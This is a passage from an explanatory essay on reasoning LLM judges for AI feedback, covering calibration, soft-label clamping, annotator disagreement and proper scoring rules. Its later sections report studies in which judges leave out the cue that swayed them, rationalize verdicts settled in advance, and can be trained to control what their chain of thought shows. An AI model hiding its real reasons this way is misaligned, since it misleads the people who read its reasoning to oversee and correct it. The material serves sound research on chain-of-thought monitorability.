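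More reasoning did not help either. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the same unseen rules at three levels of effort. It scored 86.7 at low effort, 86.6 at medium and 77.7 at high, where it produced eight times as much text as at low. The longer reasoning may have led the judge to abandon correct verdicts, as in the third pattern that Zhang and colleagues describe, or the drop may have a simpler cause, such as long outputs that ended before the verdict. DynaGuard also gained nothing from reasoning on these rules, scoring 79.4 with it and 79.6 without.

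### When people disagree about the answer

Suppose again that a group splits 60 to 40 in favor of answer B to the mother's question. Researchers who need one right answer for a test can either drop the question or record B as correct. If they drop all such questions, the test contains no disputes. If they record B, a judge that gives B a probability of 99 percent gets the same full marks as one that gives it 60 percent, even though the 60 percent matches the group exactly and the 99 percent leaves almost no room for the minority's view. Reasoning could therefore raise a judge's accuracy while making its labels less representative, and the accuracy score would not show the change.

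Most of the tests described so far leave such questions out. Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from DynaBench. Yu and colleagues dropped any ranking that either of their two checkers rejected. For Multi-Crit, the annotators first discussed sample items until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. Xiong and colleagues then kept a judgment only if all three annotators agreed, or if two did and the third called it a tie. The conflicts in Multi-Crit are between criteria, not between people.

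AdaGuard's hard cases come closer to contested principles because models disagreed on them, and people may well disagree on some of them too. But each case still has a single correct verdict, written by a model, so a judge gets credit for matching that verdict but not for recognizing that another reading is possible.

This filtering may also make reasoning look more helpful than it is. It keeps the questions on which careful readers agree, and those are the questions where careful reading helps a judge most.

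In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well models predict disagreement among annotators. Several people had judged each item, deciding whether a social media post contained hate speech or expressed a certain emotion, or whether one chatbot answer was more helpful than another. Each model read the annotators' guidelines and an instruction to consider why people might disagree, then estimated what share of annotators would say yes. If 40 percent had said yes and the model estimated 10 percent, its error was 30 points.

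Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series with ordinary chat models with the same base, at sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. On contested items, where between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models gave the better estimates in only 18 percent of comparisons. Longer reasoning produced no significant improvement.

On randomly chosen items, where annotators mostly agreed, the reasoning models did better in 62 percent of comparisons. Ni and colleagues point out that developers train these models on problems with one right answer. That training may lead a model to settle on one answer, which works well when people agree and badly when they disagree.

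Prompting a chat model to think step by step had the opposite effect, improving the estimates in 70 percent of comparisons on contested items. So writing out reasons does not in itself hide disagreement. A chain of thought can explain why one parent would call the warning about trust a lecture and another would find it useful, as long as the model has not learned to settle on a single verdict. For a group whose members disagree, a chat model with a step-by-step prompt may be a better choice than a model trained to reason, even if the reasoning model scores higher on JudgeBench.

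Using a larger judge did not solve the problem either. Larger judges predicted the majority label better in 87 percent of comparisons, but gave better estimates on contested items in only 57 percent. Of the results on nuanced principles, this one gives the least support for saving up for a larger judge.

These findings transfer only partly to AI feedback, because Ni and colleagues asked the models to predict what people would say, whereas Constitutional AI asks a judge which answer fits a principle better. On contested items, asking a model to state a percentage gave better estimates than sampling ten yes-or-no verdicts and counting them in 98 percent of comparisons. A group that wants labels to reflect a split among its members could therefore ask the judge to estimate the split, instead of asking for a verdict and relying on the judge's probabilities to match it.

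*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024), an older paper, is less encouraging about step-by-step prompts. It argues that chain-of-thought prompting fails on subjective tasks such as labeling emotion and morality, because the format calls up ready-made lines of reasoning that change little with the examples in the prompt. If so, a judge might apply a standard account of what lecturing is, even after the group has shown it several examples of what its members mean by the word. The two results do not strictly conflict, because a model can be good at listing the usual reasons for disagreement and still be slow to learn how one particular group sees things.

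Adding examples to the prompt did not reliably help in the tests by Ni and colleagues. They used five examples, four showing agreement and one showing a split. These improved the estimates in 80 percent of comparisons on randomly chosen hate speech items, but made them worse in every comparison on pairs of chatbot answers, the items closest to AI feedback.

The remaining option is training, which worked well for written policies. According to Ni and colleagues, training a small model to predict how people's judgments will split takes thousands of items, each labeled by several people. By that standard, the few hundred expert ratings that so improved the judge of philosophical arguments would not be enough. A group can at least avoid making the shortage worse by having several members label each example. If only one member labels each example to save effort, the data won't show where members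 disagree, and a judge trained on those labels can't learn it.

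## What reasoning does to the judge's confidence

When a judge answers directly, its labels vary with the difficulty of the case. An easy comparison might produce a label of 0.95 for answer A, and a hard one might produce 0.55. When the judge reasons first, nearly every label is close to 0 or 1.

This happens because the judge reads its own reasoning before it chooses "A" or "B". If the reasoning ends with the remark that (B) respects the son's privacy better, "B" is almost the only sensible next word, even if the decision was close. The probability of "B" then measures how well the verdict fits the reasoning, which is weak evidence of whether the verdict is right.

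The judge's doubt now lies earlier, at the point where its reasoning could have gone either way. Its overall probability of choosing A is a sum over all the chains of thought it might write:

P(A) = sum over chains of P(chain) × P(A, given that chain)

Suppose the judge would favor A in six attempts out of ten and B in the other four. Across attempts, P(A) is about 0.6, but any single attempt gives A a probability near 1 or near 0. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in models trained to reason. Once a judge had written its reasoning, its verdict probabilities were so sharply peaked that they added almost nothing to a plain count of verdicts.

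### Soft, hard and clamped labels

Soft labels had worked better than hard ones for the direct judge. Bai and colleagues suspected that this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. On their test comparisons, the judge's probabilities roughly matched how often it was right.

Bai and colleagues could not get soft labels from the reasoning judge without sampling several chains for every comparison, so they clamped its probabilities instead. Clamping to 20–80 percent raises any probability below 20 percent to 20 percent and lowers any above 80 percent to 80 percent. This improved the results slightly, and clamping to 40–60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

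Bai and colleagues describe these improvements as qualitative and give no scores for them. The improvements are decent evidence that unclamped labels from a reasoning judge are harmful, but they don't show how much clamping helps or whether 40–60 is the best range.

### What clamping does to the reward

If d is the preference model's score for A minus its score for B, its predicted probability that A wins is σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Training minimizes the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label p:

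loss = −p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p. It is zero only when the prediction σ(d) equals the label p, which happens at d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The table shows this target value of d for several labels, before and after clamping.

| Judge's probability for A | Target d, unclamped | Target d, clamped to 20–80 | Target d, clamped to 40–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
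| 0.999 | 6.91 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A reasoning judge rarely produces values like those in the last two rows. Clamping to the 40–60 percent range leaves it with practically two labels, 0.6 and 0.4. This makes mistakes less harmful, since a wrong verdict at 0.99 pulls the score difference 4.6 in the wrong direction, while a clamped one pulls it only 0.41. With a smaller difference in reward, the trained model also gains less from taking a favored trait to extremes, which may explain what Bai and colleagues saw.

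The drawback of clamping is that it gives a clear case and a near tie the same label. Suppose a stranger asks for a child's home address, and 98 percent of a group's members prefer the answer that refuses. On the mother's question about her son's messages, 60 percent prefer B. The reasoning judge names a winner in both cases, and clamping gives each winner 0.6. That matches the members' split on the mother's question, but their split on the home address would justify a score difference of 3.89, almost ten times the difference implied by 0.6. The preference model therefore learns to treat disclosing the address, a serious breach of the child's safety, as no worse than a debatable lecture.

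The preference model can recover some of the lost information by learning from many similar comparisons. The loss depends linearly on p, so for pairs that the model cannot tell apart, their average label sets the target. If a share q of the judge's chains pick A, the average clamped label is 0.4 + 0.2q. In clear cases, where every chain picks A, the average label is 0.6 and the target is 0.41. In close cases, where 60 percent of chains pick A, the average label is 0.52 and the target is 0.08, so the preference model can still learn which cases are clearer.

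But this works only if the judge's own answers vary. A judge that always counts a warning about trust as a lecture will give the same answer even when the members are evenly split, so its labels won't reflect their disagreement, with or without clamping.

### Averaging over several chains

An alternative to clamping is to run the judge several times on the same comparison and use the share of verdicts for A as a soft label. If five of eight runs favor A, the label is 0.625. Its standard error is √(0.625 × 0.375 / 8), or 0.17, so the judge's true share could easily be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.85. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 takes about 94 runs of the judge per comparison.

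A group training a preference model probably doesn't need the precision of running several reasoning chains on each pair. The model averages over similar comparisons anyway, so one chain on each of 8,000 pairs may well train it better than eight chains on each of 1,000.

Dadkhahi and colleagues get more out of a small number of chains by also letting the judge declare a tie. From the counts of verdicts for A and for B, they compute a margin:

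margin = ½ × ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

A 5-to-4 vote for A gives a margin of 0.09 and a 9-to-0 vote gives 1.15, though majority voting would count both as a win for A. The second number is how often the judge declared a tie. A formula with three parameters converts the two numbers into probabilities that A is better, B is better, or neither is. The researchers fitted the parameters on labeled examples, and the results stopped improving at around 100 examples.

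The test used pairs of answers from RewardBench 2, including some where both answers were acceptable or neither was. On safety questions, with 12 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash per pair, the method chose the correct label 72 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for a majority vote. More than 12 runs brought little further benefit.

The fitting matters because how often a judge declares a tie depends heavily on the prompt. Dadkhahi and colleagues found that Gemini declared ties 12, 21 and 38 percent of the time on the same data when given three slightly different prompt wordings. Parameters fitted on translation tasks also worked poorly on RewardBench 2, so a group would need labeled examples of the kind of judgment it needs.

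Dadkhahi and colleagues used the fitted probabilities only to choose a verdict, but a group could also use them as soft labels by counting half the probability of a tie towards each answer. The judges in their study were all fairly large, and the two with published sizes have 80 and 120 billion parameters.

### Grades lose their spread too

A judge that grades answers one at a time has the same problem. The Swiss charter's judge graded without reasoning, so its averaged grades could fall between whole numbers. If a judge first writes that an answer deserves an 8, the average will be almost exactly 8, so two answers of slightly different quality can get the same grade.

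*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that reasoning narrowed the spread of grades, and that the average grade consistently worked better than the single most likely grade. With the average grade, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 settings, which included both grading one answer at a time and grading two side by side.

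When judges ranked two answers instead of grading them, reasoning mostly helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. This makes sense if a grade depends on small differences in preference while a ranking depends only on picking the right winner. Wang and colleagues give a good reason to grade without reasoning, but much less reason to avoid it in Constitutional AI's format, where the judge picks one of two answers, as long as the group has another way to get a soft label.

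### Asking the judge for a probability

One such way is to have the judge state a probability in its answer, such as 70 percent confidence that A is better. The judge can then reason, name a winner and still report some doubt. The reported number can be taken at face value if the judge is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence.

Researchers usually measure how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more verdicts. If a judge is 90 percent confident on 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, the gap is 0.10. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

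Subramanian measured the ECE of judges that stated a probability and of decision models, which write nothing. The table lists some of each.

| Judge | How it judges | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 0.019 |
| DReX-Max | Decision model | 0.024 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 0.030 |
| d1 | Decision model | 0.031 |
| GPT-5.6 | Reasoning | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Direct | 0.056 |
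| Kev-4B | Decision model | 0.058 |
| GPT-5.6 | Direct | 0.075 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning | 0.087 |
| Clef | Decision model | 0.132 |

Reasoning halved GPT-5.6's calibration error, so it does not always make a judge overconfident. But Opus 5.5 had the highest calibration error of the four commercial language models, even though it reasoned and was the most accurate. The best decision models were better calibrated than any judge that reasoned.

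The comparison between GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning is imprecise because the two ECE figures may come from different questions. Subramanian pooled the results across test sets but gives no accuracy for the reasoning judges on two of them. Subramanian also gives no ECE for Qwen3.5-4B, the small judge that gained so much accuracy from thinking.

A low ECE is not enough by itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) points out that a judge can reach an ECE of 0 by reporting the average success rate for every case, which would be useless as a label. Kev-4B's ECE is about as good as Haiku's, but Kev-4B is worse at detecting its own errors than stronger decision models such as Jev.

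### Small judges and divided opinions

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies whether small judges can predict disagreement, measured as the share of a population that would prefer answer B to answer A. The test set has 1,000 prompts, each with two answers and ten votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash cast the votes, taking on a different randomly chosen persona for each one.

The table compares several ways of getting a probability from two small judges. The error columns show the root-mean-square difference between the judge's probability and the share of votes, in percentage points.

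| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B, ECE | Gemma-2-9B, error | Qwen-2.5-7B, ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, without reasoning | 0.118 | 35 | 0.185 | 43 |
| Stated, after reasoning | 0.087 | 33 | 0.169 | 40 |
| Share of 10 chains | 0.140 | 35 | 0.217 | 44 |
| Share of 30 chains | 0.137 | 35 | 0.208 | 43 |
| Next-word probabilities | 0.129 | 34 | 0.210 | 42 |
| Next-word probabilities, rescaled | 0.083 | 29 | 0.153 | 34 |
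| Stated, after training with calibration rewards | 0.088 | 28 | 0.102 | 30 |

Reasoning improved the stated probabilities of both judges. A single stated probability was better than counting the verdicts of 30 reasoning chains, which takes many times as much computing. Going from 10 to 30 chains barely helped, so having too few chains was not the main problem. The chains must have agreed with one another more often than the voters did.

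Ni and colleagues likewise got better estimates on contested items by asking the judge for a percentage than by counting verdicts. A small judge also seems to do better when it writes out its reasons before stating the percentage.

The estimates were still poor. After training, even the better judge was typically off by 28 points, so it could easily mistake a 60–40 split for near-unanimity. The noise from using only ten votes as the target accounts for at most a third of the squared error. The personas also reflect a model's idea of how people differ, which may not match how members of a town council or a patients' association differ.

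Longer reasoning may not help either. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models given more room to reason can become more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. It tested them on reasoning traps rather than on judging answers, so the finding may not apply to AI judges.

### Rescaling and probes

Rescaling, or temperature scaling, takes the least work of the repairs in the table. It divides ln(p / (1 − p)) by a constant chosen to make the resulting probabilities fit a set of labeled examples. With a constant of 3, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and 0.7 becomes 0.57. Unlike clamping, this keeps clear cases distinct from close ones. For Gemma, rescaling lowered the ECE slightly more than training did.

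Rescaling confidence scores suits a judge that answers directly better than one that reasons first. It can widen the gap between 0.99 and 0.999, but after a judge has written out its reasoning, that gap seems to carry little information about its actual uncertainty.

Another repair is to train a probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model at the last word of its output and estimates the chance that the verdict is right. The judge itself stays unchanged, and the method needs only one reasoning chain. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes on judges that reason, using data from a collection of about 23,000 labeled comparisons, then tested them on two other sets.

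| Judge and test set | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, share of 10 chains | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, JudgeBench | 0.188 | 0.171 | 0.119 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 8B, RewardBench | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

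On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter judge with a probe was better calibrated than the 70-billion-parameter judge without one. On the easier RewardBench, the probes were less well calibrated than the judges' own stated confidence. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the judges get most of RewardBench right, so their usual high confidence matches their accuracy, while the probes' confidence is too low.

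The probes also worked on human preferences, where there is no correct answer and the label is the response a person preferred. For the 8-billion-parameter judge, using a probe instead of stated confidence lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.166 to 0.093. This is closer to what a divided group needs. But a probe requires access to the model's internal numbers, which rules out most commercial judges, and thousands of labels, which few groups could collect.

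### Rewards for honest probabilities

Developers can also train the judge to state better probabilities. In the last row of the table from Li and colleagues, the judge reads a pair of answers and states a probability p that B is better. It then receives a reward based on a single vote y, which is 1 if the voter preferred B and 0 otherwise:

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer B. A judge that gives B a probability of 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.76, while one that gives it 0.99 gets only 0.61. In general, the average reward is highest when the judge's probability equals the true share of voters who prefer B. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and this one is based on the Brier score.

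Plausible alternatives can reward a judge for misstating its confidence. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between p and y, a judge that stated 0.6 would receive an average reward of 0.52, while one that stated 1 would receive 0.60. Training would then teach the judge to state 1, which hides the minority. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticizes two earlier training methods because their rewards are not proper scoring rules and so do not necessarily encourage calibration.

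A related method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), suits questions that have a right answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward is that score minus the squared difference between it and q. At 90 percent confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A model that is right 60 percent of the time earns 0.36 on average if it reports 60 percent confidence, and 0.20 if it always reports 100 percent.

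Squared error also has an advantage over the logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, because squared error has an upper limit. Li and colleagues tried both, and squared error gave a lower ECE for each judge. They suspect that the logarithmic penalty made training unstable by punishing confident mistakes so heavily.

None of these rewards guarantees a calibrated judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that limited data, imperfect training or a change in the material can spoil calibration, and advises checking it on examples kept out of training. Agnihotri and Kapoor saw the effect of such a change in their 26-billion-parameter decision model, which marked solutions to math problems without reasoning. After they fitted its probabilities on 1,024 labeled answers, its overall ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the next-word probabilities of the model it was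 built on, fitted in the same way. But on problems that the answering model mostly failed, the judge gave solutions an average 28 percent chance of being right, and only 17 percent were.

Training for calibration takes many votes, but it doesn't need several votes on each example. Li and colleagues compared training on 50,000 pairs with one vote each to training on 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. The judges trained on single votes matched the voters' split more closely, probably because they saw ten times as many different prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because those judges were trained with reinforcement learning, while the judges trained on ten-vote averages used ordinary fine-tuning. The single votes also came from many different personas, so votes on similar prompts could still reveal a disagreement. A group with only a few hundred examples can't rely on this, so it still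 needs several members' votes on each.

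## Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

If a group publishes its judge's labels, members can see which answers won. If it also publishes the reasoning, they can check how the judge interpreted their principle. A member who finds that the judge treats any mention of trust as a lecture can propose clearer wording for the principle. Bai and colleagues used chain of thought partly for this kind of openness, to make the AI's decisions explicit during training.

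The check works only if the reasons produced the verdict. If they didn't, the verdict is rationalized, and members may spend an evening redrafting a word that made no difference. Suppose the judge picks answer B to the mother's question, the one that suggests talking to her son first. Its written reasons could mislead the members in three ways:

- The judge may have settled on B before writing anything, then written six checks that favor B.
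- The reasons may leave out what decided the case. The judge might pick B because a note attributes it to a child psychologist, but write only about the son's privacy.
- The judge may be right for the wrong reasons. The members like B because it starts with a conversation, while the judge likes its tidy paragraphs.

In the last case, the written reasons may still be the ones that produced the verdict. If the judge chose B for its layout and wrote that down, the members can see the fault and correct it.

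### Testing for each failure

All the numbers in this example are invented. A group has 200 pairs of answers and wants to know how far it can trust its judge's reasons.

One test is to add a cue to the answers and check whether the judge mentions it in its written reasons. The judge decides each pair twice, with the note "written by a child psychologist" first under answer A and then under answer B. Moving the note changes 60 verdicts. Running the judge twice with the note in the same place changes 10, so the note probably accounts for about 50, a quarter of all pairs. The judge mentions the psychologist in only 6 of the 60 changed cases, so anyone who relied on its reasons would miss most of the effect.

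Next, the group edits the reasoning. It takes 100 chains of thought that led to B, changes one sentence in each so that it calls B's brief warning a long lecture, cuts everything after that sentence, and has the judge continue. The verdict moves to A in 35 cases, so the written reasoning affects the verdict in those cases. The other 65 are harder to interpret, because the judge may have ignored the sentence or noticed the mistake.

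If the group can read the judge's internal numbers, it can also train a probe to predict the verdict before the reasoning begins. The probe gets 85 of 100 verdicts right. This is weak evidence that the verdict is fixed in advance, because the judge picks the more cautious answer 80 percent of the time, so always guessing "cautious" would do nearly as well. Even a much better probe would not prove that the reasoning has no effect on the verdict, because some cases are so clear that anyone could predict the outcome.

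Finally, members write down why they preferred each answer. The judge agrees with their choice on 150 of the 200 pairs, but in 45 of those 150 (30 percent), its reasons don't match theirs. Its choice and its reasons both match in the other 105, or 52.5 percent of all pairs.

### Reasons that leave out the deciding cue

Researchers first planted cues in questions that models answered themselves. Jia and Mu (2026) summarize two of the best-known results in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave plausible reasons for biased answers without mentioning the bias. In a 2025 Anthropic study, when reasoning models relied on hints, they mentioned them less than 20 percent of the time.

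In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the planted-cue test on six AI judges. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts. In one version of the test, the researchers added a note dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the dates. For five of the judges, the table shows how many percentage points more often they picked a text when it carried the newer date, and how often their reasons mentioned the date.

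| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Factual answers, date mentioned | Creative texts, shift | Creative texts, date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on creative texts and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but it still swayed them about as much as it swayed GPT-4o and Llama. The judges also favored texts attributed to experts most, then people, then AI models, but almost never mentioned the author. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found the same omission, with judges usually citing the quality of the content to defend their verdicts.

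It can make sense to prefer newer factual answers, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but a date is a poor reason to prefer a story. If a judge prefers an answer because of its date, its written reasons should mention the date.

A more serious limitation is that the output format required each judge to give its choice before its reason. Reasons written after a choice cannot have produced it. The experiment is therefore good evidence about judges that answer directly and then explain, but weaker evidence about judges that reason first. A group that uses a direct judge and asks for an explanation afterwards should expect this problem. In tests by Jayarao and colleagues, thinking made a small judge steadier under most planted cues, but that result doesn't show whether a judge's written reasons mention a cue that does sway it.

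### Verdicts settled before the reasoning

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied whether models decide whether to refuse a request before they start to reason. They did not study how models judge other models' answers. They tested four open models from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families, all of which write a chain of thought before replying.

A probe read each model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe correctly told them apart 84 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe given only that token itself did little better than guessing.

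Ri and colleagues then cut each chain after its first fifth and had the model write eight final replies from that point. The eight replies mostly agreed on whether to refuse. Turning thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of requests, depending on the model and type of request.

Between 15 and 34 percent of the chains still looked like deliberation, swinging at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. But 71 to 92 percent of those swings had no significant effect on the reply, and about three quarters came when the outcome was already almost certain. The few that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the reply in the same direction as the text, so real deliberation does occur, but rarely.

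These findings may partly carry over to judging safety, where thinking barely helped Qwen3-1.7B, as one would expect if the model had mostly decided beforehand. Developers train models heavily to refuse certain requests, and that habit could settle a reply early, but models have no such habit for a principle that a patients' association wrote last month. Ri and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies of ordinary reasoning tasks, which found that early internal states reveal the answer to easy questions but are much less informative for hard ones.

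Jia and Mu found a similar effect of difficulty by editing chains of thought. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters followed the error, and the ordinary accuracy of the two that are general-purpose models.

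| Questions | Gemma-2-9B, accuracy | Gemma-2-9B, followed error | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, followed error | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, followed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 86.5 | 3.9 | 55.3 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Exam subjects | 74.8 | 22.3 | 40.8 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

On school math, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the error, so the written steps had little influence on its answer. It followed the error far more often on hard questions. For example, it followed a changed number in 3.9 percent of cases on school math and in 64.5 percent on harder multi-step arithmetic. The type of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the question. The model trained to reason followed fewer errors than the other two, probably because it had learned to check its work.

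The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. Two people who reviewed a random sample counted 24 percent of Gemma's hard-reasoning cases as following the error, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. But their figures were 15 percent for exam subjects and zero for school math, so hard reasoning still had the highest rate.

A small judge applying a nuanced principle probably works near the limit of its ability, where the text it writes most influences its verdict. Its written reasons are therefore more useful to readers, but mistakes in them can also more easily lead to a wrong verdict. If the judge misreads "lecture" in its first sentence, the mistake is likely to carry through to the verdict. Errors a quarter of the way into a chain of reasoning misled Gemma 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 22.5 percent for errors three quarters of the way in.

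There are two reasons for caution. Jia and Mu used questions with right answers and measured difficulty by how often the model gets them wrong, which has no clear equivalent when members disagree about the answer. Their test also cannot detect a cue that the written reasons omit. A judge may rely on every sentence it writes and still have chosen those sentences because of a note about a psychologist that it never mentions.

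### Whether small judges depend more on what they write

A large model may need its written reasoning less than a small one does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing anything down when they have lower perplexity from pretraining, meaning they predict text more accurately. A forum post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), collects further evidence of this link. Small models usually predict text less accurately than large ones from the same family. If the pattern applies to judging, a small judge can do less reasoning without writing it down, so it depends more on its written reasoning.

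Several other results also suggest that weaker models depend more on the reasoning they write. Llama, the less accurate of the two general-purpose models in Jia and Mu's experiment, followed planted errors more often than Gemma on every set of questions. On JudgeBench, reasoning helped Qwen3.5-4B about twice as much as GPT-5.6, although GPT-5.6 had less room to improve. Constitutional AI ran a version of the cutting test by leaving out the model's self-criticism. This noticeably worsened only the small models' revisions, so those models were probably using the criticism they wrote.

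But some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from the extra computation alone, as the results from the judge with ten unwritten steps suggested. Better results therefore do not prove that the content of the text caused the improvement.

The way developers train small judges could also weaken the link between reasons and verdict. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows. Many small reasoning judges learn from chains of thought that a larger model wrote. GuardReasoner, for example, learned from reasons that GPT-4o wrote to fit a known verdict, and it might well have learned to write its own reasons to fit a verdict too.

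Developers may be able to strengthen the link again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no labels, and it made the chains matter more to the final answer. It would not by itself make a judge's reasons good, because a poor reason such as "B wins because it has tidy paragraphs" can still be highly informative about the verdict.

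### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. In its example, someone writes that a presentation went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it uses a bulleted list.

For each pair of answers, Gemini 3 Pro prepared a reference explanation of why one answer was better. It then checked whether the judge's reasons contained the deciding points. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, where Gemini based the reference on several people's written reviews. The last column shows the share of all pairs on which the judge got both the verdict and the reasons right.

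| Judge | Right verdict | Wrong reasons, as share of right verdicts | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no thinking | 72.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 | 34.9 | 47.2 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no thinking | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |

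Qwen3-4B trails GPT-5-chat by less than 5 points when only the verdicts count, but by 21 when the reasons must also be right. Thinking did not improve Qwen3-4B's verdicts on this set, but it improved its reasons enough to close a third of the 21-point gap and about a quarter of the corresponding gap with GPT-5-thinking. Both versions of Qwen3-4B wrote an explanation, so the comparison is between long and short reasoning. DeepSeek's reasons got slightly worse with thinking.

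RRM-32B is the larger of the two judges that *Reward Reasoning Model* trained by rewarding correct picks. It reasons at length and is about as accurate as the other judges, but it gave the wrong reasons for 59 percent of its correct verdicts.

Gemini wrote the reference reasons and did the marking, which probably favors judges whose reasoning resembles Gemini's. Lai and colleagues accept that a verdict can have several valid justifications, but argue this matters little because the best models rarely fail the test. That defense is weak because the best models may also reason like Gemini.

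Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, avoid part of this problem by using human-written reasons. They broke each person's explanation into separate points and measured what share of them appeared among a judge's five main reasons. The best models matched only about 40 percent. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini gave similarly accurate verdicts, but o3-mini's score for reasons was almost 50 percent lower.

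In one case, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters for an app called Tips. Both models chose the right answer. o3 checked the lengths and noticed that the losing answer never named the app. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which promised ads "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether that was true. An answer could easily fool a judge like this by announcing that it respects the son's privacy.

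Some judges that don't write reasons show a related weakness. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and Wang (2025) found that deleting the question barely changed the scores that reward models gave to solutions, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the argument changed them a lot. The scores seemed to depend mostly on whether a solution was internally consistent, and little on the question itself.

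### Training that scores the reasons

Training a reasoning judge usually rewards only the verdict, which can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judges this way, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons rose in five of six comparisons. For the larger judge on HelpSteer3, that share rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, although the judge's verdicts became slightly more accurate.

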